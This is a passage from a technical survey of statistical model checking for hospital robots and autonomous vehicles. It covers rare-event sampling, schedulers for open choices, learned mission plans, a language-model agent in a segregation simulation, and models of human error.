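Raising the probability to 1 would be better still. Every run would then end in a fall with a weight of exactly one in a million, so a single run would give the right answer. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) explains that such a perfect change always exists, but that using it requires already knowing h.

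Programs often use the cross-entropy method to find a good change to the probabilities. The program simulates a batch of runs, picks out the harmful or nearly harmful ones, adjusts the probabilities to make such runs more likely, and repeats. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2012) applies this method to a repair system with 40,320 states, small enough for PRISM to compute the exact answer. The average estimate was within 2% of that answer, and the variance was more than 100,000 times lower than with ordinary sampling. The number of runs needed for a given precision falls by about the same factor.

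### How importance sampling can hide the danger

Now suppose the patient can also slip on a wet floor, with probability nine in a million, whether or not they obey the robot. The true h is then about ten in a million. A designer who hasn't thought about slipping still changes only the probability of ignoring an instruction, and makes 2,700 runs.

About 98% of such analyses contain no slip. Their estimate is roughly one in a million ± 10%, and the narrow interval makes it look reliable even though it is a tenth of the true value. An analysis that does contain a slip can give an estimate that is far too high. If the patient obeyed all three instructions and then slipped, the run has a weight of (0.99/0.5)³, or 7.8, and raises the estimate to nearly 0.003, almost 300 times the true value. The estimates are correct on average over very many analyses, but a single estimate is unreliable.

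Jégourel and colleagues warn that a changed model may produce many harmful runs, but if they are the wrong ones, the result can be "gross errors and overestimates of confidence". The program computes the interval from the weights in the sample, and the large weights are missing, so the interval does not reveal the error. In their test on a network of chemical reactions, the first set of changed probabilities appeared to have a very low variance, but later sets showed that this was an error. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) adds that it is not hard to find cases where importance sampling does much worse than ordinary sampling.

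The designer can limit the damage by making half the runs with the original model and computing every weight against the mixture of the two models, so that no weight can exceed 2. But a single slip in 2,700 runs would still make the estimate about 65 times too high. The slips also remain just as hard to find, so the designer still has to think of them.

### Speed-ups with human drivers

The hospital studies used ordinary sampling. Some of the closest experiments with importance sampling are about automated cars among human drivers.

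Zhao and colleagues studied drivers who cut in front of an automated car. They took 403,581 lane changes from recordings of ordinary driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and kept the 173,692 in which the gap between the cars was closing. They described each one by the other driver's speed, the size of the gap and the time to collision, and shifted the distributions of these variables towards riskier behaviour for the simulation. A thousand simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles on real roads.

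O'Kelly and colleagues tested a complete driving system based on deep learning, with simulated cameras and with other drivers whose behaviour a neural network had learned from videos of motorway traffic. Importance sampling produced only 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling. This result isn't directly comparable with that of Zhao and colleagues, who measured their gain against real driving, but the number of random quantities probably explains much of the difference. With three, it is fairly clear which way to shift the probabilities. O'Kelly and colleagues had to search over the parameters of the driver model and the starting position and speed of every vehicle. A hospital mission with two patients, two doctors and dozens of random choices is probably closer to this harder case.

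### Importance splitting

In importance splitting, the designer divides the path to the harm into levels, and the program restarts the simulation from the runs that get furthest. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the harm is that a patient's fatigue reaches 0.95. Fatigue rises continuously, so every harmful run must first pass 0.70, 0.75 and so on. The program makes 1,000 runs and saves the complete state of each one at the moment it reaches 0.70. Say that 120 do. The program copies each saved state eight times and picks 40 of them at random for a ninth copy, which makes 1,000 again. It continues all of these with fresh random numbers until they reach 0.75 or the mission ends, and so on up to 0.95. The counts below are invented:

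| Fatigue level | Runs started | Runs that reach it | Product of the shares so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 120 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 95 | 0.0114 |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 110 | 0.00125 |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 88 | 0.000110 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 102 | 0.0000113 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.00000102 |

Multiplying the six shares gives an estimate of about one in a million from 6,000 partial runs. In the ideal case, where the chance of reaching the next level doesn't depend on how a run reached the current one, a half-width of 10% would take about 125,000 partial runs instead of 384 million full ones.

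Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, used this method for two automated cars that move into the same lane at the same moment, each with a human driver behind it. Their levels were six nested ellipses around each car, and a collision meant that the innermost ellipses touched. One car could detect the other within a certain area and turn back. The larger this area, the rarer the collisions:

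| Size of the detection area | Splitting | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

The methods agree where both found collisions, which is encouraging, but the zeros from ordinary sampling are odd. Zaker and colleagues describe the set-up as 100 trials of 100 runs. The smallest non-zero estimate that 10,000 ordinary runs can give is 10⁻⁴, so the reported 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ must come from more runs. Both non-zero values fit a million runs. If the third row also had a million, and the true probability were 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, ordinary sampling would find no collision only about once in 2,000 analyses. Either they made fewer ordinary runs in the rarer cases or splitting overestimated the risk.

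### When splitting fails

Splitting depends on a score that rises as the harm gets closer, such as the patient's fatigue or how close two cars are. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls finding a good score a "well-known highly non-trivial task". Fatigue is no use as a score for slips on a wet floor, because a rested patient may be closer to slipping than an exhausted one.

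Timing causes a similar problem. Suppose a patient is hurt only if they step through a doorway in the same half-second as the robot. The patient's position alone doesn't show whether the robot is half a second or a minute away, so the program copies many runs that cannot end in a collision. Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, say that existing methods fail for a potentially large class of such models. They instead work backwards from the harm to calculate which combinations of running timers can still lead to it. They describe their experiments as preliminary.

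Copies can also be too similar. In the hospital model, the simulator draws a patient's fatigue rate once per walk, so copies made halfway through a walk share that rate and differ only after the next random event. After several levels, all 1,000 runs may descend from two or three unusually frail patients. The copies are then far from independent, so the designer can't put the counts into the Clopper–Pearson formula. The usual solution is to repeat the whole procedure and compute an interval from the spread of the results. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes the statistical guarantee as asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of very many samples. Such an interval therefore isn't sound by the definition used for ordinary sampling.

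Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018) ran into most of these problems at once in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*. In their model, an airliner with a faulty altimeter flies between two mountain peaks, and the pilot has to notice the fault and climb. Even with a million runs per level, ordinary splitting mostly died out at the first levels. With ten million, the program ran for 65 days without a result until the computer accidentally shut down.

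They finally got an answer by dividing the possible altitude errors, reaction times and winds into thousands of small boxes and using splitting inside each box. The average of 32 repetitions was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The spread they report gives an interval whose upper end is about 24,000 times its lower end. For a simpler version without turbulence, their method gave 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ and a different published method gave 1.7 × 10⁻⁴¹. They say they don't know why the results differ.

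### The far tail of the human model

Even if all of these techniques work perfectly and the designer estimates h to within 10%, the result still depends on the model's assumptions about very unusual behaviour, for which there are hardly any data.

In the staircase example, h was one in a million because patients ignored each instruction with probability 0.01, independently. If instead one patient in 1,000 is confused and ignores every instruction, while the others ignore 0.9% of instructions, h rises to about one in 1,000. The overall share of ignored instructions is still 1%, so a designer who measured only that share would notice no difference. Assuming independence would therefore underestimate h by a factor of about 1,000, and importance sampling under that assumption would have produced the same wrong estimate in half an hour.

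The shape of a distribution matters in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential curve and a Pareto curve, which has a heavier tail, fitted their time-to-collision data almost equally well. Their measures of fit differed by 0.23%, and they chose the exponential "for simplicity". To illustrate how much this can matter, here are two such curves with the same mean, applied to the time a person takes to step out of the robot's way. (The numbers are ours and don't come from the driving data.)

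| Reaction time longer than | Exponential | Pareto, shape 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| the mean | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 2 × the mean | 0.135 | 0.134 |
| 5 × the mean | 0.0067 | 0.012 |
| 14 × the mean | 0.0000008 | 0.00008 |

Among 500 recorded reaction times, the designer would expect three reaction times longer than five times the mean under one curve and six under the other. That difference is too small to choose between the curves. Under either curve, the sample would probably contain no reaction time longer than 14 times the mean. Yet if a person gets hurt only when they react that slowly, the choice of curve changes h by a factor of 100.

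The airliner model is an extreme case. In its simplest version, with no wind, a crash requires an altitude error of roughly 1,400 feet and a pilot who takes at least 200 seconds to react. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak gave the altitude error a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 feet, which puts the required error 14 standard deviations from the mean. They gave the reaction time an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 seconds and computed a crash probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If one faulty altimeter in a million were wrong by 1,400 feet for some other reason, such as ice on a sensor, the probability would be about 10⁻⁹. They say they chose the distributions for illustration.

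More data would help, but data on people can miss rare behaviour and reactions to machines. The zero-failure bound also applies to people, so observing 300 patients who never panic still leaves open a panic probability of up to 1%. Nobody can speed up these observations by changing the probabilities. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that the behaviour of human drivers can be estimated, and they note that their traffic recordings contain no information about how people react to automated cars.

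Deliberate misuse may have no meaningful probability. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) describes a worker who starts a robot in safety-override mode, fetches a part and puts it on the table while the robot is moving. How often this happens depends on the factory, the supervisor and how much the safety stop annoys workers. The study therefore simulates such sequences to assess how dangerous they are, not how likely. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), a simulated person learns to provoke accidents, for example by reaching through a feed opening. It makes sense to run such a search before any importance sampling, because it can reveal hazards the designer overlooked, such as a wet floor.

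The designer can then keep the guess separate from the estimate. They start every run with the rare behaviour already happening, such as a patient panicking, and use ordinary sampling to estimate the probability of harm in that situation. Suppose this probability is 0.02. If patients panic in between one escort in 1,000 and one in 100,000, then h is between 20 in a million and 0.2 in a million. To meet the target of one in a million, panic must occur in no more than one escort in 20,000. Showing that from observation alone would take about 60,000 escorts without a panic, or 12 years at this hospital.

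## Handling choices that have no known probability

Nobody may know exactly how often patients panic, but a designer can usually defend a rough range. For some choices, even a rough range can't be defended. Suppose a nurse has to bring a dressing kit to the robot and can take either of two corridors. The mission succeeds with probability 0.95 if the nurse takes the short corridor and 0.60 if they take the long one. The hospital has no rule about which corridor to use, and nobody has recorded which one nurses take.

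In this mission, the nurse first picks a corridor, and the kit then has some probability of arriving in time. The choice of corridor is nondeterministic, which means that it has no probability.

A simulator has to choose one corridor in every run. If it chooses each with equal probability, its estimate converges to (0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 0.775, and more runs only narrow the interval around that number. The probability of success could be as low as 0.60, so 0.775 is not a guaranteed minimum. There is also no evidence that nurses split evenly, so 0.775 is not a forecast. If nine out of ten take the short corridor, for example, the mission succeeds with probability 0.915.

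If the nurse makes several trips, measuring how often nurses take each corridor might not be enough. As with patients who ignore instructions, the result also depends on whether the same person tends to repeat the same choice. If the nurse tosses a coin before each trip, the probability that three trips all succeed is 0.775³, or 0.465. If half the nurses always take the short corridor and half always take the long one, it is (0.95³ + 0.60³)/2, or 0.537.

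### Schedulers and the range of answers

A Markov decision process is a model that combines open choices with random steps whose probabilities depend only on the current state and the option chosen. A scheduler is a rule that settles every open choice. Once the designer fixes a scheduler, the model is fully probabilistic and has a single success probability. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) states that the scheduler "may radically affect the system's behaviour".

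The minimum success probability is the lowest value that any scheduler produces, and the maximum is the highest. Here they are 0.60 and 0.95. If the nurse decides by tossing a coin, fair or not, the success probability lies between these two values.

The range widens if the nurse can react to events. Suppose the short corridor fails only when a parked bed blocks it, which happens 5% of the time, and the nurse can see the bed before choosing.

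| What the nurse does | Success probability |
|---|---|
| Always takes the short corridor | 0.95 |
| Always takes the long corridor | 0.60 |
| Takes the short corridor unless a bed blocks it | 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.98 |
| Takes the short corridor only if a bed blocks it | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |

The last nurse is hardly realistic, but an analysis of all schedulers includes that nurse. Exact tools normally let the scheduler use the model's entire state, even parts that nobody on the ward could see. The minimum can therefore be too low and the maximum too high.

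Which end of the range matters depends on who makes the choice. For the nurse's choices it is the minimum, because the designer can't control the nurse. The designer can program the robot to follow the best scheduler, so the maximum shows what is achievable when only the robot's choices are open. If both have open choices, the designer wants the robot rule with the highest minimum over everything the nurse might do. This is a probabilistic version of the game approach mentioned earlier.

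### How Uppaal settles open choices

Uppaal's simulator makes the model fully probabilistic before it starts. *Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2011) defined the race between waiting times described earlier. If the winning component can send several messages, the simulator picks one with equal probability, though designers can set their own probabilities for these choices. *Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2012) extended the race to the class of automata that the hospital models use.

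The 2011 paper illustrates the effect with two players, Axel and Alex, who share one hammer and have three nails each to drive in. Each needs between 59 and 150 seconds, so an analysis of best and worst cases gives the same result for both. With uniformly distributed hammering times, Axel wins 59% of the time, a figure that depends on the uniform distribution as much as on the players. In *UPPAAL-SMC* (2012), component A waits up to 1 time unit and component B waits up to 2. If both waits are uniformly distributed, A beats B with probability 0.75. If B represented a nurse who always hurried, its wait would not be uniform, and A might never win.

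According to Uppaal's documentation, the simulator assumes that every delay has a defined probability distribution. Uppaal supplies a default where the designer specifies none, so it can produce an estimate even if the designer never considered a particular delay.

In the 2020 escort study, Lestingi and colleagues left open whether the robot sets off or recharges when it leaves its idle state. If they kept Uppaal's default, the robot chose between the two with equal probability each time. The estimated probability that the patient collapses would then apply only to a robot that chooses this way. It would not be a worst-case estimate, and it would not describe a robot that recharges when its battery is low.

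A robot that made different choices could give very different results in the same model. If it always chose to recharge, the patient would never walk and the probability of collapse would be zero. If the timing of stops is also left open, a fresh patient could walk for 140 seconds, stop for just over a second and walk for another 140 seconds, reaching full exhaustion by the study's fatigue equation. That takes less than five minutes, the period for which the study found the probability of collapse negligible. Over all schedulers, the probability of collapse within five minutes therefore ranges from 0 to 1.

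The group's later models removed this choice by assigning it to an orchestrator with fixed thresholds. This is the best remedy whenever the real machine makes the choice and the designer knows what rule it will follow.

### Checking every scheduler

An exact checker can compute the minimum over all schedulers without listing them, by working backwards from the end of the mission. In the bed example, the nurse's options are worth 0 and 0.60 if the bed is there, so the lower value is 0. If the bed isn't there, they are worth 1 and 0.60, so the lower value is 0.60. One step earlier, chance decides whether the bed is there, so the checker takes the weighted average: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. To get the maximum, it takes the higher value at each choice instead. With two options in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ simple schedulers, but the checker compares only two numbers per state.

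The result holds for every scheduler, but exact checking is still infeasible for most models with continuous fatigue and battery charge. An alternative is to check a cruder model that allows every behaviour the original allows, and possibly more. Gu (2022), in *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, did this for collision avoidance, replacing a continuous vehicle model with a conservative discrete-time one. If the cruder model has no collisions, neither does the original, but a collision in the cruder model may be an artefact of the approximation.

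When there are only a few open choices and people make them without reacting to events, the designer can instead analyse each option separately. For the two corridors, this means two ordinary SMC analyses. To have 95% confidence that both intervals are correct, the designer allows each an error probability of 2.5%. The Okamoto bound then requires 877 runs per corridor, instead of 738, for a half-width of 0.05.

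Some open choices make no difference to the outcome. For example, if the robot and the nurse finish a task at the same instant, the order in which the simulator processes the two events may not affect anything later. If a tool can prove this for every open choice, it can use any scheduler, and the ordinary interval holds for every scheduler. But David and colleagues point out that partial order reduction, one technique for proving this, can add considerably to the computing time and can't resolve the choices for some models.

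### Sampling schedulers

If the model is too large for an exact checker, a program can pick schedulers at random and run SMC on each. Storing a scheduler as a table with an entry for every state would again take too much memory. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) introduced a way to represent the whole scheduler by the seed of a random number generator instead.

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) explains a current version. Each scheduler is a 32-bit number. When a run reaches a state with k options, the program joins this number to the state's description and hashes the result into another number that looks random. Dividing that number by k leaves a remainder, which determines the option. The same scheduler therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, and the program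 never has to store the choice. To stop the simulated nurse reacting to things they can't see, the designer can leave those things out of the hash.

Testing many schedulers requires a stricter confidence level for each. With 100 independent 95% intervals, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The usual correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of schedulers, which here leaves 0.05% for each. The Okamoto bound then requires 1,659 runs per scheduler for a half-width of 0.05. At 0.65 seconds per run, as in the short escort, all the runs take about 30 hours.

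If the lowest of the 100 intervals runs from 0.57 to 0.67, then with 95% confidence the minimum success probability over all schedulers is at most 0.67. But there may be a much worse scheduler that the program never drew. If disaster requires one particular option in each of 20 states with two options each, about one scheduler in a million leads to it. A sample of 100 would include such a scheduler about once in 10,000 attempts.

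More sampling helps only if bad schedulers are reasonably common. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) relates the effort of finding a near-optimal scheduler to the share of schedulers that are near-optimal. D'Argenio and colleagues note that calculating the probability that a sample includes an optimal scheduler essentially means solving the original problem. They conclude that sampling can guarantee a bound on only one side in finite time.

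For the robot's choices, sampling can give the designer what they need, which is a minimum success rate that the robot can achieve. If the interval for a sampled scheduler runs from 0.90 to 1, then, at the stated confidence, the robot can succeed at least 90% of the time against the modelled people. The designer can install that scheduler even if a better one exists. For the nurse's choices, the designer needs a minimum success rate that holds whatever the nurse does. Sampling can show how badly the mission might go, but it cannot guarantee that minimum.

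D'Argenio and colleagues' own method deals with trade-offs. A robot that waits for patients to rest may arrive late, so the designer might want to see every scheduler for which punctuality can't improve without raising fatigue, or fatigue can't fall without reducing punctuality. The method approximates this set, known as the Pareto front, in constant memory. It gave useful results on benchmarks too large for the exact checker Storm.

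### Learning a mission plan

Unlike random sampling, reinforcement learning uses the results of earlier simulations to guide its search for a scheduler. A program tries actions in simulation, rewards those that lead to good outcomes, and gradually settles on a rule for choosing actions. The designer then fixes the rule and estimates its success with SMC.

*Probabilistic Mission Planning and Analysis for Multi-agent Systems*, by Gu, Enoiu and colleagues, applies this to a Volvo use case, a quarry with four autonomous vehicles. A wheel loader digs up stone and loads it into trucks. Each truck takes its load to one of two primary crushers and then to a secondary crusher. Only one truck at a time can use each location, and people sometimes walk across the roads.

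Gu and colleagues began with a detailed model of a vehicle that steers around pedestrians, and used Uppaal to estimate the delays. In one example, the direct route takes 10 time units with probability 0.4 and 18 with probability 0.6, while a detour without pedestrians takes at least 15. The direct route is slightly faster on average, at 14.8 time units, but it would miss a deadline of 16 with probability 0.6.

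They put these travel times into a simpler model of the whole mission and simulated it many times. A run that finished all its tasks earned a reward equal to the square of the time left over, and a run that didn't received a fixed penalty. An algorithm called Q-learning used these runs to fill in a table with a value q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The values should satisfy

q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + d · max q(s′, a′)],

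where R is the immediate reward, d is a discount on later rewards, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An extra automaton then looked up the table and always took the available action with the highest value. This settled the vehicles' choices, and Uppaal could estimate how well the finished plan worked.

The team checked whether vehicles did each task in the right place and order, never shared an exclusive location, and met their time limits. Every estimated probability was above 99.8%. The team had set both the half-width and the error probability to 0.001. Under the stopping rule that gave 29 runs in the hospital study, these settings produce "above 99.8%" when about 3,450 runs all succeed, so the simulations probably contained no violations.

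However, all four queries have the form "whenever this happens, that is true". The timing query requires that whenever a vehicle has finished all its tasks, the clock is below the limit. A vehicle that never finishes also satisfies this query, so a designer who copied it would need another one to check that each vehicle finishes its tasks.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the plan adapts to pedestrians. A lone truck normally used the primary crusher closer to its final destination. When they modelled many slow pedestrians near that crusher and repeated the learning, the truck switched to the other one. The pedestrians appear at random at a rate the researchers chose, so the 99.8% figure applies to pedestrians who behave that way and isn't a minimum over everything pedestrians might do.

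Gu describes learned planning as "sound but not complete". "Sound" here means that any plan the method returns meets the requirements; it doesn't refer to an interval's coverage. "Not complete" means that the method may fail to find a plan even when one exists. Gu's alternative, based on graph search, is sound and complete but doesn't scale to large numbers of vehicles.

Uppaal Stratego, an extension of Uppaal, combines the two approaches. As D'Argenio and colleagues describe it, the tool first uses exact model checking to rule out every action that could break a hard constraint. It then learns which of the remaining actions work best and evaluates the result with SMC. For a hospital robot, the designer could set a hard constraint that the robot never sets off without enough charge, and use the learning step to improve punctuality.

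The final evaluation of the chosen scheduler needs fresh runs. Suppose a program tries 100 schedulers, each with a true success probability of 0.80, and runs each one 100 times. The best of them will typically show about 90 successes by luck. If the designer reports 0.90 from those runs, the confidence interval around that estimate is wrong, even though each calculation was correct.

A designer could also look for the nurse's worst behaviour by rewarding the learner for making the mission fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses, and any bad scheduler it finds is a real problem in the model. But if the learner finds nothing below 0.75, that doesn't prove the minimum is 0.75. The learner may have stopped too early, or never tried an unusual combination of choices that would lower the probability further.

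### Running a neural network inside the simulation

Many robots already follow a learned policy, often a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs an action. If the network is fixed, it determines all of the robot's choices, so the simulator can call it whenever the robot has to decide.

Gros and colleagues call this deep statistical model checking. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), they tested it on Racetrack, a simplified driving problem in which a vehicle must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes the network as a black-box oracle. The simulator needs only the network's outputs, so the network's size doesn't affect the number of runs. The designer still needs an executable model of everything around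 the network.

If the model is small enough, an exact checker can query the network for its action in each state and compute the success probability without sampling. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains that applying a fixed policy to a Markov decision process leaves a purely probabilistic model, which Storm can check.

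This works only if the policy settles every open choice, and a robot's network doesn't choose the nurse's corridor. If the nurse's choice remains open, the designer still has to find the minimum over what the nurse might do, with the robot's behaviour fixed.

### Language-model agents

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, put a language model inside a simulation and analysed the simulation with SMC. They used Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two types live on a grid and move to a random empty cell if too few of their neighbours are of their own type. Their grid had 20 × 20 cells and about 320 agents, and an agent was happy if at least 70% of its neighbours were of its own type.

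Ordinary agents recognised their own type by comparing stored labels. One agent instead read a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and used a language model to classify the sentences. The prompt described the agent as a fan of blue or of red. The model could only add one to the count of similar neighbours or the count of different ones. The original rules then determined whether the agent was happy and where it moved.

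Blando and colleagues first tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on four messages, in both roles, three times each. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, often chose the wrong count and once got stuck. The 2-billion model got stuck whenever it had to classify three neighbours at once. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters each passed all 24 tests. Even if the tests were independent, those results would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%. The tests probably weren't independent, because the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero. The hardest test had three neighbours, but an agent in the simulation can have eight.

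The main analysis used the 4-billion model and estimated the average share of happy agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals at most 0.1 wide. Both versions of the simulation needed 20 runs.

| | Ordinary agents only | One language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Language-model calls per run | 0 | 61 |
| Total time | about 2 s | 8,917 s |
| Time per run | about 0.1 s | 446 s |

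Each call took about 7.3 seconds. The share of happy agents rose from about 0.65 to almost 1 in both versions, and statistical tests showed no significant difference between the two versions. Blando and colleagues conclude that the language model didn't change the dynamics.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because one agent makes up about 0.3% of the population and even its serious mistakes would hardly affect the average share. In a hospital team of a robot, a patient and a doctor, however, mistakes by a robot that uses a language model could decide the outcome of the mission. The run times and the failures of the small models are more useful results. At 446 seconds per run, the 410 runs that guarantee a half-width of 0.05 for a success probability would take about two days. Bounding the probability of a harm at one in a million would require 3 million runs without that harm, which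 would take 42 years on one machine.

### When the statistics still apply

The interval formulas apply however an agent makes its decisions, provided that the runs are independent and all have the same success probability. A language-model agent can break both conditions in ways that a simple automaton can't.

Runs are not independent if anything carries over from one to the next. In the study by Blando and colleagues, the statistical tool MultiVeStA gives every run its own random seed. The updated software also builds a new simulation for each run, whereas in an earlier version modellers sometimes had to clear leftover data by hand. An agent that keeps a conversation history or notes has more data to clear between runs. Suppose a designer makes 400 runs in 20 sessions of 20, and the agent remembers earlier runs in the same session. If all the runs in a session tend to end the same way, the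 designer has only about 20 independent results, and the half-width for an estimate near 0.5 is about 0.23 instead of 0.05.

The agent also has to stay the same. Blando and colleagues ran the language model on their own machine, partly to avoid changes to an external service. If a provider updates the model halfway through an analysis and p drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the estimate will be about 0.90, which is wrong for both versions. An update after the analysis also makes the estimate wrong, but this is harder to notice because the old estimate stays on file. A robot that continues to learn on the ward gradually becomes a different agent from the one the designer tested.

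Even with independent runs and a fixed agent, the estimate applies to the ward only if the agent behaves there as it did in the simulation. The prompt in the Schelling study describes the language model as "an agent in a simulation model". That is harmless when the task is to sort sentences about sky and fire, but nobody would give this prompt to a robot on a ward, and a language model may act differently without it. The inputs should also match. A robot that received a line of text about each patient in simulation may have to work from a camera image and a half-heard answer on the ward.

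Simulated time can also differ from real time. A simulator can pause the mission clock while it waits for the language model, but real patients and doctors keep moving. At 7.3 seconds per call, ten decisions take 73 seconds, about a fifth of the 350-second limit in the doctor–patient mission. The designer must therefore include the response time in the model, preferably as a distribution measured on the hardware the robot will use.

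## Checking the assumptions about people against evidence

A designer can measure a robot's response time in an afternoon, but needs much longer to find out how often patients do what a robot asks, how often they stop for no apparent reason and how quickly they tire. The hospital models take these patient values from ready-made profiles, and small changes in them can change an estimate substantially.

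### What a hundred observations leave open

Suppose a mission succeeds only if the patient follows ten independent instructions. Bersani and colleagues give their "focused" patient a compliance probability of 0.99 and their "nominal" patient 0.95, so the mission would succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 for the first and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599 for the second. Choosing between these two plausible labels would therefore change the estimate by about 30 percentage points.

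Observing 100 instructions may not show which profile fits real patients. If patients follow 97 of them, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for compliance runs from 0.915 to 0.994, which includes both 0.95 and 0.99. Raising the two ends to the tenth power gives a success probability between 0.41 and 0.94. Two hundred observations would usually be enough to tell the two profiles apart. Estimating the success probability to within 0.05 would take about 1,300 observed instructions if compliance is 0.99, and about 2,900 if it is 0.95.

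More simulated runs can't replace these observations, because they give no information about which profile fits the ward.

The designer can at least include this uncertainty in the result by running the analysis at each end of the compliance interval and reporting the range from the lower limit of the lower estimate to the upper limit of the higher one. For 95% confidence overall, the permitted 5% error has to cover both the observations and the simulations. Using only the two ends works only if success rises steadily with compliance. In the hospital models it may not, because an obedient patient also stops when told to rest, and may arrive later than one who ignores the instruction and keeps walking. The designer should therefore also test some values in between.

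### Modelling human error

Ignoring an instruction is only one way people can disrupt a mission. Lestingi and colleagues' study of human errors starts from a taxonomy by Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human reliability. It classifies errors by what an observer would see, such as a delayed or omitted action, not by why the person made them. A patient who didn't hear the robot and one who refuses to move therefore count as the same case.

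The taxonomy has eight types of error, and the study covers six of them with five additions to the automata. (The other two are repeating an action and replacing it with an equivalent one. They don't fit a model in which nobody can start walking twice in a row, and in which there is no alternative to walking, such as running.)

| Addition | What the person does | What determines how often | Error types |
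|---|---|---|---|
| Heed/Ignore | Ignores an instruction and carries on as before | The compliance probability | Delay, intrusion |
| Free Will | Starts or stops without an instruction | A random number, drawn at regular intervals, and a threshold | Premature action, reversal, insertion |
| Timer Expired | Takes so long over a task that the robot gives up | The extra time allowed | Omission |
| Safety Violation | Leaves a safe mode too early, for example by speeding up near the robot | A constant rate λ | Insertion, intrusion, premature action |
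| Critical Status | Faints or has another sudden health problem | A probability that rises with fatigue | Intrusion |

"Insertion" means an extra action that does no lasting damage, and "intrusion" means one that prevents the mission from succeeding.

A patient who ignores an instruction usually only delays the mission, because the orchestrator checks the situation at fixed intervals and can repeat the instruction. If the patient obeys each time with probability 0.95, independently of earlier responses, the probability that they ignore it three times in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The true probability is likely higher, since real inattention tends to persist.

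For a person who leads the robot, the time limit in Timer Expired is the distance divided by their walking speed, multiplied by 1 + δ. With 42 metres to walk at 1.4 m/s and δ = 0.5, the doctor has 45 seconds before the robot treats them as unresponsive and the service fails. In Safety Violation, the probability of leaving the safe mode within t seconds is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of λ = 0.01 per second, about a quarter of people would leave it within 30 seconds.

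### How far the error rates move the estimates

Lestingi and colleagues gave each kind of error three levels of likelihood and combined these levels into nine profiles. An "inattentive" person ignores more instructions than a "normal" one, a "busy" one wanders off and overruns more often, an "inexperienced" one leaves the safe mode sooner, and a "critical" one is more likely to collapse. In four other profiles, the same errors are less likely. The researchers then simulated three hospital missions, changing one person's profile at a time and keeping everyone else's normal.

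The first mission is the familiar one with a doctor and a patient, and the second has two of each. The third is an emergency on a ward, where a doctor and the robot race for the same medical kit and another doctor later treats the patient with the robot's help.

| Mission | Time limit | Everyone normal | One profile changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | 700 s | about 80% | Patient inattentive | about 55% |
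| | | | Patient critical | about 25% |
| Two patients | 1,500 s | about 80% | Doctor who waits for a delivery busy | about 75% |
| | | | Frailer patient critical | just over 10% |
| Ward emergency | 600 s | about 90% | Doctor in the race, any profile | about 90% |

The researchers chose each time limit so that, without any of these errors, the mission would reach the highest estimate Uppaal reports at these settings. In the "normal" column, ordinary error rates alone therefore lowered the estimate from that maximum to 80% or 90%.

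The effect of a person's profile depends on their role. A doctor being busy hardly affects success when they are waiting for the robot to bring something, but when a busy doctor has to lead the robot, the study reports that success drops by about 50% in the first mission and 70% in the second. Inexperience makes no difference when the doctor leads, because a healthy person walks at about 1.4 m/s and the robot moves at only 0.26 m/s, so the two are rarely too close. In the ward emergency, where the doctor works beside the robot, inexperience reduces success by more than 70%.

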